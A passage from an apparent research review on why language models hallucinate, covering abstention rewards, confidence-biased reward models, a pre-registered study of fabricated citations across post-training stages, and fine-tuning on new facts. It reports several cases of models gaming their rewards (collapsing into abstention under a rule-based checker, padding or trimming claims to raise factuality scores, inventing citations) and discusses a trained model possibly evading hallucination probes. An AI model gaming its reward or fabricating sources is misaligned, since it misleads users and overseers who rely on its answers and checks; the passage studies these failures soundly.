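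Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The three larger models correctly refused more of the word problems, between 79% and 85%, so they made fewer errors. Their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 solvable problems, fell by 3 points for Llama 3.1 and did not change for the two Qwen models. Llama lost more accuracy when half the training problems were unanswerable, averaging 25% on solvable problems, compared with 36% when none were.

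When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the smallest model hardly changed, refusing 4% of the word problems. It learned to refuse only when the share was at least 30%. This may be because it almost never refused at first, so training had few refusals to reinforce.

The refusals also spread to factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of these, up from 1%, and its instruction-tuned version refused 99%, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all of their answerable test questions were in mathematics or physics, so a model that had learned to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well.

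Refusals fell after reinforcement learning, as the narrow reward-hacking explanation predicts. The repair is weaker evidence for this explanation because it changed both the training problems and the reward available for refusing. There was also no SFT comparison, and imitating solutions to the same solvable problems might have removed refusals too.

### Correcting a reward model that favours confidence

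Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, kept the training prompts fixed and changed the reward model. They first tested whether reward models give a response a higher reward just for expressing confidence. They took responses from RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, and made two copies of each. One copy ended with a random confidence score from 7 to 10, the other with a score from 0 to 3. Both reward models in their main test, one of them a DPO model used as an implicit reward model, consistently gave the confident copy a higher reward, even when people had rejected the response.

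To correct this, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model to favor high confidence in preferred responses and low confidence in rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with the original and the corrected reward models, using the same 20,480 prompts, some of which asked the model to state its confidence.

The models' stated confidence became more accurate. Across six test sets, the average calibration error for direct answers fell from 0.459 to 0.375 for Llama and from 0.411 to 0.327 for Mistral, with a drop for both models on every set. Average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, so the models were wrong about as often but stated lower confidence. The models gave an answer with a confidence score, so the experiment did not measure abstention.

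This is reward hacking in the narrow sense, though it affects the confidence expressed in a model's answers, not the number of false statements in them. The correction was also far from complete. When Llama answered GSM8K questions without written working, it got only 12% right, and its calibration error was still 0.84.

Leng and colleagues report that reinforcement learning generally worsened calibration compared with SFT, but it did not always increase overconfidence. When none of the training prompts asked for a confidence score, Llama's calibration error on direct answers fell on four of the six test sets, while Mistral's rose on five. The reward model's bias seems to matter most when training prompts ask the model to state its confidence.

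### Changing only the score for abstaining

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) extends the argument about guessing to science problems. It conjectures, "without claiming causality", that rewarding only the final answer leads models to guess and check when they cannot derive a solution. It suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards by training Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The two-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. The three-valued reward was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention.

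Their training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response with the group's average reward. It makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely, by an amount called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and three wrong answers. Under the two-valued reward, all four receive −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-valued reward, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The abstention has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to abstain.

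More generally, if a group of G responses contains c correct and w wrong answers, the mean under the three-valued reward is (c − w)/G. An abstention earns 0, which is above the mean exactly when wrong answers outnumber correct ones. Under the two-valued reward, an abstention earns the same lowest score as a wrong answer, so training never favours it. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of flaw as compression, in which a score maps different behaviours to the same value.

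The table gives average results on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, which the models answered without documents to consult. The SFT versions learned to imitate the correct answers.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
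| Qwen2.5 7B, three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Changing the score for abstaining cut Llama's errors by about two thirds and Qwen's by about four fifths, because both models answered fewer questions. They also gave fewer correct answers than under the two-valued reward, and slightly fewer than before any of this training, so there is no sign that the training added to their knowledge.

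The models trained on the three-valued reward chose well when to abstain. The Llama version declined 48.5% of questions, answered 31.0% correctly and answered 20.5% wrongly. If the Llama trained on the two-valued reward had declined the same share at random, it would have answered about 19% correctly and 33% wrongly. Compared with that two-valued version's actual results, the three-valued version lost one correct answer for every seven or eight errors it avoided.

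When Llama could consult retrieved documents, the three-valued reward did raise its share of correct answers, from 37.7% to 44.4%, and cut its errors from 54.1% to 18.8%. The model presumably got better at reading the documents, which already contained much of the information. Qwen's share of correct answers fell slightly, from 38.6% to 37.6%, even with documents.

#### How the error rate follows the score

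Wei and colleagues also tried intermediate scores for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG with documents provided. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *a*. Guessing then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2, the threshold in the second column of the table.

| Score for abstaining | Guess if confidence exceeds | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
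|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Each increase in the score led to fewer errors and more abstentions, as expected from the scoring argument. This pattern is probably the clearest evidence that the reward controls how often these models guess. Raising the score from −1 to 0 halved the errors and lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 lowered accuracy by another 6.1 points and the error rate by only 3.6 points.

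The effect also appeared on a subset of CRAG questions that models failed to answer correctly under nearly every training method. Llama trained on the two-valued reward gave wrong answers to almost all of them. With the three-valued reward, it abstained on 84.5% and was wrong on 15.5%. Since nearly every attempt at these questions failed, Llama must have learned to attempt them partly from easier questions.

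#### Imitation produced even more errors

The SFT results complicate the case for reward hacking as a cause of hallucination. Imitating correct answers, with no reward, eliminated abstention and left both models with more errors than the two-valued accuracy reward did on the same questions. Both methods probably led to errors because neither encouraged abstention.

Changing the SFT examples also reduced errors. In a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the question "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. Without documents, this reduced Qwen's errors to 11.3%, slightly fewer than with the three-valued reward, but the model answered only 9.8% of questions correctly. Llama's errors fell to 33.5% and its correct answers to 19.9%. Reinforcement learning balanced errors against correct answers better, possibly because it adapted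 to what the model could answer as training went on, while the relabelled examples stayed fixed.

If the true reward is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the two-valued reward led to hacking in the narrow sense only when the models had no documents. In that setting, training on the two-valued reward lowered the true reward from −20.9 to −26.7 for Llama and from −38.7 to −42.0 for Qwen, even though accuracy rose. With documents, the same training raised the true reward from −16.4 to 4.5 for Llama and from −7.9 to −2.3 for Qwen, because the models could find many more of the answers.

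The results do not seem to depend on the choice of grader. When three different language models were used to grade answers on CRAG with documents, the error rate of the Llama trained on the three-valued reward was between 18.2% and 20.2%. Wei and colleagues also trained larger models. The gain was smaller for Llama 3.3 70B, whose average error rate fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, but its share of correct answers stayed at about 51%. All of these models had already been through their developers' post-training, so the experiments show how a reward can change a model's tendency to guess, but not how that tendency first arose.

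### Exploiting a reward for factuality

A reward that penalises errors can also go wrong. Wei and colleagues normally used a language model to check answers during training. When they replaced it with a simple rule-based checker, Llama's error rate on CRAG with documents fell to 3.6%, but it gave essentially no correct answers and abstained on almost every question. This was probably because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, which made abstaining the safest choice. The true reward fell from 5.3 before training to −3.6. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense, but it led to abstention instead of hallucination. The model would have ranked far above the others in an evaluation that counted only errors.

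When answers can be long, a model has more ways to exploit a score. If the reward is the share of an answer's claims that a checker can confirm, an answer with 20 claims, 16 of them true, scores 80%, while an answer with three safe claims scores 100%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can raise its reward by giving less detail. Rewarding the number of true claims would discourage short answers, but the model could then list many true facts that have little to do with the question. In both cases false claims would become rarer without the model knowing any more, and the user would get a worse answer. The warning is about what could happen, so it is weaker evidence than the collapse that Wei and colleagues observed.

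*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes scoring the reasoning as well as the final answer. A language model checks whether the supplied evidence supports each of the N sentences in the reasoning, and the total reward is

R_final = R_answer + (1/N) · Σ R_factuality(sentence).

This penalises an invented step even if the final answer is right, but averaging the sentence scores could reward padding. If a supported sentence scores 1 and an unsupported one 0, reasoning with two supported sentences out of four gets 0.5 for factuality. Adding four sentences copied from the evidence would raise the score to 0.75 without removing either unsupported sentence.

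### Using the model's activations as a reward

*Features as Rewards* (2026) takes the reward from a model's activations instead of from a checker that reads its answers. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and uses Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the checkable claims in Gemma's long answers and uses web search to label each one as supported or hallucinated. Probes then learn to predict those labels from Gemma's activations.

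When a probe flags a claim as a likely hallucination, Gemma writes a correction or a retraction. Other probes grade it, and the grade is the reward for reinforcement learning. Probes are much cheaper to run than web searches. Goodfire ran about 360 training steps for roughly $2,500. The same amount would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

On 999 test prompts, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly through corrections inserted into Gemma's answers. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the corrections fixed 12 or 13 directly and prevented another 35 by keeping Gemma from building on earlier mistakes. Inserting corrections into the untrained model's answers already achieved about 25 of those 35. The trained model avoided about 10 more by making fewer false claims initially. Goodfire describes it as more cautious about unsupported claims,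 so this part of the reduction may also come from making fewer claims overall rather than from a gain in knowledge.

A model trained on rewards from probes might learn to change its activations so that the probes no longer detect its errors. Goodfire prevented this by running the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applying the probes to that copy's activations. The trained model could still have learned wording that kept the probes from detecting its errors there, but Goodfire reports that the probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations, so there was no sign that it had exploited the reward.

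Goodfire did not train a comparison model on a flawed reward, so the experiment does not test whether reward hacking caused Gemma's hallucinations. It does show that Gemma's activations contained information about which claims were likely to be false, and that Gemma did not fully use it. The result also suggests caution about the failed probe in Wen and colleagues' study, because that probe came from a single question about being helpful, while Goodfire's probes learned from labelled examples of true and false claims.

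## A pre-registered test with fabricated citations

Language models often cite papers and court cases that do not exist. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark on which 13 models hallucinated between 14% and 95% of their citations. It also mentions an analysis of 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference. About two thirds of those citations were completely made up.

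Reward hacking could easily produce fabricated citations if the grader never looks up the sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea on models that developers had already released. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and statistical tests in May 2026, before querying any model, which left little room to choose an analysis after seeing the results. The study did not change any model's reward, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the training experiments of Wei and colleagues. However, it has the advantage of following the same models through each stage of ordinary post-training, starting from the base model.

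### The questions, models and prompts

The 900 questions call for a source in US federal case law, academic research or medicine, and they fall into three groups of 300. For the well-known group, the correct source is heavily cited, such as a Supreme Court decision with at least 100 citing references. For the obscure group, a source exists but has only 2 to 49 citations. The unanswerable group has no correct source because Naboulsi built these questions around invented works. He searched four databases to make sure that nothing had a similar title. All the real sources date from before 2023, so every model's training data could have included them.

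The main analysis uses twelve open models in three families. Tülu 3 8B and Tülu 3 70B start from Meta's Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 13B starts from its own base model. Each family includes the base model, the versions after SFT and after DPO, and the final release. In the two Tülu families, the last step is reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

Each model answered every question under four prompts:

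- the question alone;
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations;
- the question with a note that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation;
- the question with a request for at least three detailed paragraphs, which did not mention sources.

### Checking the citations

A language model extracted 40,840 citations from the 43,200 answers, and a program looked them up in databases of papers and court cases. For the 31,980 citations that the program had not confirmed, a second language model with web search, the judge, checked only whether the cited work exists. Naboulsi counts an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations is fake. This measure is much narrower than hallucination, because an answer that makes several false claims but cites nothing counts as clean. So does an answer that cites a real paper with no bearing on the question.

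The checks were often wrong. In a sample that Naboulsi labelled by hand, the judge was right about 48 of the 60 citations it had called fabricated, but the program was right about only 12 of the 20 it had confirmed as real. Naboulsi therefore had the judge re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations. The paper gives the main results with and without this correction, and calls the uncorrected version the registered pipeline. Naboulsi did all the labelling alone, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

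The judge also became stricter partway through. It labeled 37% of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and about 49% of the rest, although the mix of citations hardly changed. Naboulsi had it judge 500 citations a second time and found no sign that the shift differed between prompts, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference. A separate test found no sign that the shift differed between training stages.

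Counting by answer introduces another bias. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of real citations, it will flag 10% of answers with one real citation and 27% of answers with three. This error alone would make models that cite more seem to fabricate more.

### Most of the rise comes with SFT

Naboulsi estimates with a statistical model that, on obscure questions, fabrication rose from 4.8% of answers for the base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The table gives the raw rates over all questions and prompts. Its last column is the fabrication rate divided by the citation rate, which is roughly the share of answers with citations that include a fake one.

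| Model | Stage | Answers with a citation | Answers with a fabrication | Fabrication among citing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | Base | 5.3% | 3.3% | 62% |
| | SFT | 54.9% | 34.1% | 62% |
| | DPO | 76.1% | 49.4% | 65% |
| | Final | 76.3% | 48.9% | 64% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base | 21.3% | 9.4% | 44% |
| | SFT | 61.5% | 35.6% | 58% |
| | DPO | 79.8% | 51.1% | 64% |
| | Final | 80.3% | 52.8% | 66% |
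| Tülu 3 70B | Base | 18.7% | 9.0% | 48% |
| | SFT | 66.6% | 28.5% | 43% |
| | DPO | 84.1% | 40.7% | 48% |
| | Final | 84.2% | 40.7% | 48% |

The base models fabricated less mainly because they rarely cited anything. When they did cite, the OLMo and larger Tülu base models included a fake citation about as often as their final releases did. This suggests that post-training mainly taught these two families to cite more, though the comparison is rough because a base model may cite mostly when it has a real source to cite. The smaller Tülu also became more likely to include a fake when it cited. Part of that increase came from its answers with citations going from about 1.2 citations each to 1.75, since each extra citation is another chance of a fake.

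Naboulsi also compares the stages by odds, which are the probability of a fabrication divided by the probability of none. The odds were 10.0 times the base model's after SFT, 17.1 times after DPO, and 17.0 times in the final releases. With a base rate of 5%, an odds ratio of 10 gives a fabrication rate of about 34%, and a ratio of 17 gives about 47%.

In the raw rates, between 60% and 68% of each family's total rise was already present after SFT. Reward hacking in the narrow sense doesn't easily explain that part, because SFT has no reward. Behaviour cloning explains it more simply. If the example answers cite sources, the model learns to cite sources, including on questions for which it hasn't learned any. Reward hacking could still have contributed indirectly if another chatbot wrote some of the examples, because that chatbot's own reward training would have influenced them.

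The narrow explanation fits the next stage better. DPO raised fabrication by another 12 to 16 percentage points in every family, as we would expect if the preferred responses tended to cite more. But we can't tell from the study whether the preference was for citations or for something that goes with them, such as longer answers. The last stage changed the rate by less than two points. This is weak evidence against reward hacking, because a reward for checkable answers probably never scored citations.

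### Obscure questions and the failed prediction

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication fastest on obscure questions, but it did not. The increase in odds per stage was 1.09 times as large for obscure questions as for well-known ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.21. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the registered size. Naboulsi later added three models, which raised the chance to 83%, or 69% under the stricter threshold that corrects for multiple tests. The estimate then fell to 0.93, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.01, so a much steeper rise on obscure questions now looks unlikely in these models.

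The prediction was meant to separate incentive from capability. Naboulsi reasons that a model cannot produce a correct citation for either an obscure question or an unanswerable one, so it is about equally capable on both. If inability were the only cause of fabrication, the model should behave similarly on the two groups. An honest model would treat them differently, because an obscure question has a source that the model might fail to recall, while an unanswerable one has no source. A difference in fabrication would then point to incentive as a cause.

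However, capability does not seem to be the same across question types. When all twelve models were given only the question, their pooled fabrication rate was 16% on well-known questions, 29% on obscure ones and 55% on unanswerable ones. A model may well remember a paper with 40 citations, and a model with 70 billion parameters will probably remember more such papers than one with 8 billion. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an earlier study of GPT-4o that found a similar pattern among real subjects, with a fabrication rate of 6% for major depression and 28% to 29% for less familiar mental disorders.

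A model can also avoid fabricating a citation without knowing the right source. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that models favour highly cited papers even more than human authors do. A model that cannot recall an obscure paper might therefore cite a famous one on the same subject, and Naboulsi's judge would accept it. The gap between obscure and unanswerable questions could come from partial knowledge, such substitutions, or incentive.

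It is also unclear why the incentive should make the rise steeper on obscure questions in particular. If the grader never looks up sources, an invented citation gets the same reward on any question. Training on that reward would encourage citing everywhere, and the number of fakes would depend on what the model had learned. This would produce a broad rise, which is what Naboulsi found. A reward for correct answers could favour guessing on obscure questions over unanswerable ones, where no guess is right, but Naboulsi's hypothesis is about graders who do not check.

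The test could therefore provide only weak evidence for or against reward hacking, and its failed prediction counts slightly against it. The odds of fabrication rose more slowly on unanswerable questions than on well-known ones, with the per-stage multiplier 0.70 times as large. Fabrication started much higher on unanswerable questions, so it may have had less room to rise, though the study did not test this.

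### What happens when the prompt asks for citations

Changing only the prompt produced the clearest result. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, estimated fabrication in the post-trained models rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. In the three base models, fabrication fell from 9.0% to 0.8%, mostly because they stopped citing. Each model's weights were the same under both prompts, so the request must have caused the change.

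Longer answers have room for more citations, so one prompt asked for three detailed paragraphs without mentioning sources. The post-trained models' fabrication rate was 28.4 percentage points lower under that prompt than when they were asked for citations, and 12.6 points lower on the registered pipeline. Length alone therefore does not explain the effect, though the size of the effect depends a good deal on how the citations are checked.

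The three added models were Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 72B. With them included, the post-trained result was almost unchanged, at 35.2% without the request and 74.9% with it. But the raw rates show that the Qwen base model behaved differently from the other base models.

| Base model | Question alone | Citations requested |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
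| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Naboulsi does not know why. Perhaps Qwen's pretraining text already contained many instructions followed by sourced answers. If the model really had no preference training or reinforcement learning, then a model can invent citations on request without being trained on a reward.

#### Following instructions

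Naboulsi identifies instruction-following as the obvious alternative explanation. If a model is asked for two citations but can produce only one real one, it has to invent the other to comply. A general habit of compliance, which SFT can teach, would be enough to cause this, without any reward for looking well sourced.

The rates by question group fit this explanation. With all twelve models pooled, the request for citations raised fabrication from 16% to 45% on well-known questions, even though each of those questions has a real source, but only from 55% to 61% on unanswerable ones. The note about uncertainty cut fabrication from 29% to 8% on obscure questions and from 55% to 14% on unanswerable ones. A model that simply follows instructions would fabricate more under the first prompt and less under the second.

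Much of the effect also comes from the number of citations. In the fifteen-model analysis, the request raised the odds of fabrication by a factor 6.75 times as large in post-trained models as in base models. Adjusting for the number of citations in each answer reduced that ratio to 2.28. Naboulsi cautions that this adjustment cannot cleanly separate the part of the effect due to citation count from the rest, because the request itself changes how many citations a model gives.

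Reward hacking and instruction-following are not mutually exclusive explanations, since preference training may reward compliance. A grader who favours answers with the requested two citations and never looks them up would teach a model to invent the second one. Naboulsi answers the question in the paper's title with "possibly, but not proven", and says that settling it requires an experiment that changes the reward during training.

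The study includes only open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 36 academic-style documents by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements contained more invalid references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported conceptual claims, which Naboulsi's measure would not detect. Removing the request for citations may therefore change the form of a hallucination without preventing it.

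### Do graders reward more citations?

Reward hacking can explain the extra citations only if something in training rewarded them. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model on Tülu 3 answers, using only the number of citations in each answer, their format and how plausible the authors and venues looked. The model preferred answers from the final release of OLMo 2 to answers from the base model in 86% of 3,600 pairs.

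This preference almost vanished among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations. The model rated 856 of those as ties, preferred the final release in 38 and preferred the base model in 10, so the final release won 52% of the time if a tie counts as half. The model was therefore responding to the number of citations and hardly at all to scholarly appearance. If it learned by telling post-trained Tülu answers from base ones, as the description suggests, the result shows only that both families learned to cite more, not that the reward models used in post-training have the same preference.

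Evidence from human judgements is mixed. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, found that users preferred answers with more citations. Irrelevant citations (regression coefficient 0.27) helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). *SciArena* (2025), which collected researchers' judgements of answers to scientific questions, found that citation count had a much smaller effect (coefficient 0.039). The researchers clearly preferred citations that supported the claims next to them.

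Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons, controlling for the answers' length, content and variety of sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 points less likely to win. Hou and colleagues also gave the pairs to four language models. Skywork, the only one trained as a reward model, penalised extra citations most, by 12.8 points. Two of the others showed no significant preference.

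Ordinary users may therefore plausibly reward answers for having more citations, but graders in general do not share this preference. All three studies used answers based on retrieved documents or web searches, so they do not directly show how graders treat citations that a model invents from memory.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) changed the reward by training Qwen3-8B on legal questions with a score for citations, legal terms and length that ignored whether the answer was right. Citations rose from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer. This supports the claim that rewarding citations makes a model cite more, although the reward for length may have contributed. They checked only whether the case names looked plausible, not whether the cases existed, so the experiment does not measure fabrication.

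The trained model also stopped answering most of the questions. The share of responses that ended with the required yes or no fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and the reward for length led the model to use them all, so the answer at the end was often cut off. Sahoo and Shenk call this abstention, although the model was not saying that it didn't know. They acknowledge that they cannot separate a learned reluctance to answer from running out of tokens, and both would be reward hacking under their score.

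### Signs of fabrication in the activations

Naboulsi also tested whether probes could detect fabricated citations from the activations of Tülu 3 8B. The test used AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspect than a randomly chosen real citation, so guessing gives 0.5. The first probe, trained to separate true from false statements on general and scientific topics, scored 0.947 on unseen statements but 0.434 on 4,587 citations from the model's own answers. The second score was no better than chance, since probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 0.398 and 0.625.

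A second probe, trained on labelled citations, scored 0.886 on citations from different questions. Goodfire's probes, trained on labelled claims, likewise worked where Wen and colleagues' general deception probe had failed.

Naboulsi then checked whether the second probe was only detecting hard questions. A probe for difficulty scored 0.522 on the same task, but it measured difficulty by how often the base model gave any citation across the four prompts, which is a weak indicator of whether the right source was hard to recall. Naboulsi also ran the probes on a compressed copy of the model because the full version did not fit on the available hardware. The registered plan was to test the 70-billion-parameter model, but that test has not taken place.

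Even if the signal is real, it may have come too late to prevent the fabrication. The probe read the activations at the words of the citation, after the model had begun to write it. An unfamiliar combination of author and title could produce a signal there even if nothing in the earlier activations indicated that the model was about to invent a source.

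## How entangled features let new facts corrupt old ones

SFT on facts that are new to a model can make it get questions wrong that it used to get right. A learned habit of guessing does not easily explain these losses. Under the feature entanglement explanation, they happen because the model's representations of the new facts overlap with its representations of the old ones.

### Superposition and the size of an overlap

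*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In one experiment, a small network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles, because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere.

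Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measure the entanglement of a feature by its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all j ≠ i.

Here v_i and v_j are unit vectors, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Li and colleagues take the absolute value because two vectors with a cosine of −1 lie along the same line in opposite directions, and a change to either feature changes both. For example, three features spaced evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5 and each feature has an entanglement of 0.5.

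With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)). This lower bound is 0.5 for three features in two dimensions, but only 0.026 for 100,000 features in 1,500 dimensions, so having fewer dimensions than features does not by itself force large entanglement.

Many overlaps between features seem to reflect related meanings. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) moved Gemma 3's word vectors along scales such as beautiful–ugly. Moving "winter" towards beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across 28 scales, these side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two scales. If similar things overlap in this way, teaching a model a new fact about one city should disrupt what it knows about other cities more than what it knows about novels.

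A feature's entanglement also depends on how often it occurs in training. Li and colleagues trained toy networks with twelve features in four dimensions and found that a feature with few training examples was more entangled than the others. Its entanglement fell as they added examples. Facts that rarely appear in the pretraining text may therefore be the easiest to damage.

Feature entanglement can mean overlap between stored facts or between behaviours, such as refusing a request and admitting ignorance. The evidence on new facts in SFT concerns overlap between stored facts.

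### Unknown facts in the training data

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first measured the effect in a controlled way. They sorted questions by how reliably a model could already answer them. In their method, called SliCK, they asked the model each question many times, each time after a different set of example questions. A fact is HighlyKnown if the model's top answer is always right and Unknown if the model never produces the right answer. MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts lie in between.

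The model learned Unknown facts more slowly than facts it already knew. Its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of Unknown examples it had learned. After training on Unknown facts alone, the model answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8% if training continued until it had learned the examples.

Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without drawing on its knowledge, which is a form of behaviour cloning. When they replaced the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know", longer training stopped reducing accuracy on the questions the model still answered. However, this change removed both the new facts and the practice in answering without knowledge, so it cannot show which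 of them had lowered accuracy.

### The 15-point loss and how to avoid it

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeat the experiment and argue that interference explains the result. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Their main model is the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The questions come from a set built on Wikipedia facts and ask for a place's country, a country's capital, or the language or country of origin of an artwork.

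The model trained on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts, which taught it the question-and-answer format, and 8,000 Unknown facts. A separate set of HighlyKnown facts was held out of training, so a falling score on questions about them meant that the model was losing knowledge it already had.

In the first one or two passes through the data (epochs), the model learned the format, and its held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78.0% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. A model trained only on the known facts showed no such decline and ended at 95.8%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B behaved similarly, ending 11 to 12 points below the versions trained only on known facts.

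Accuracy fell more on the less secure MaybeKnown facts, from about 64% to 43% in the small Qwen. But on WeaklyKnown facts, training on the mixture left accuracy at about 14%, close to where it began, while training on known facts alone cut it to 4% or 5%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-known facts makes weakly known ones harder to recall. The claim that new facts, not fine-tuning itself, do the damage therefore holds only for facts the model knew fairly well.

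#### Training only part of the network

These models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between words, and feed-forward layers process each word's representation separately and seem to store many facts. Kaplan and colleagues trained one kind while keeping the other fixed.

| Layers trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known training facts | Held-out accuracy |
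|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, known facts only | none given | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Attention-only training avoided the loss because the model learned almost none of the new facts. Training just the input side of the feed-forward layers gave an intermediate result, with 24.2% of the new facts learned and 88.3% held-out accuracy. This supports the link between learning new facts and losing old ones. The practical advice is less certain. One appendix states that training a single part of the attention weights prevents forgetting but training all of them does not. The paper's figures for the small Qwen contradict this, since training all the attention weights gave 93.1% held-out accuracy and training single parts gave 90.1% to 92.7%.

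#### Holding the outputs in place

Developers often want a model to learn new facts. For this case Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation. They train the model for one epoch on known facts, freeze a copy of it as a "teacher", and then continue training on known and new facts with the loss

L = L_task + λ · KL(teacher ‖ student).

L_task is the usual cross-entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher. With λ = 1, the model learned 93.4% of the new facts, almost as many as before. Its held-out accuracy ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak. Methods that limit how far the weights can move did much worse, ending between 80.4% and 83.4% at their best settings.

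Self-distillation would probably reduce hallucination whatever its cause. Its penalty keeps the model's answers close to the teacher's, so it would also limit a growing tendency to answer without the relevant knowledge.

#### Ordinary instruction data

Kaplan and colleagues then fine-tuned the small Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. They tested it on 229 questions about facts it had known well. With ordinary SFT, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 86.9% by the third epoch and then fell to 79.5%. Accuracy ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training.

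The reported loss for ordinary SFT is 7.4 points when measured from the model's peak, but only 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 questions, when measured from where the model began. Kaplan and colleagues also did not train a version on Alpaca without its new facts, so this experiment does not show that those facts caused the loss. The remedies did little harm to the quality of the replies. A judge model preferred the self-distilled model's replies to reference answers 52.3% of the time, compared with 50.5% after ordinary SFT and 47.2% after attention-only training. These rates varied by one or two points between runs.

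### Invented cities and random identifiers

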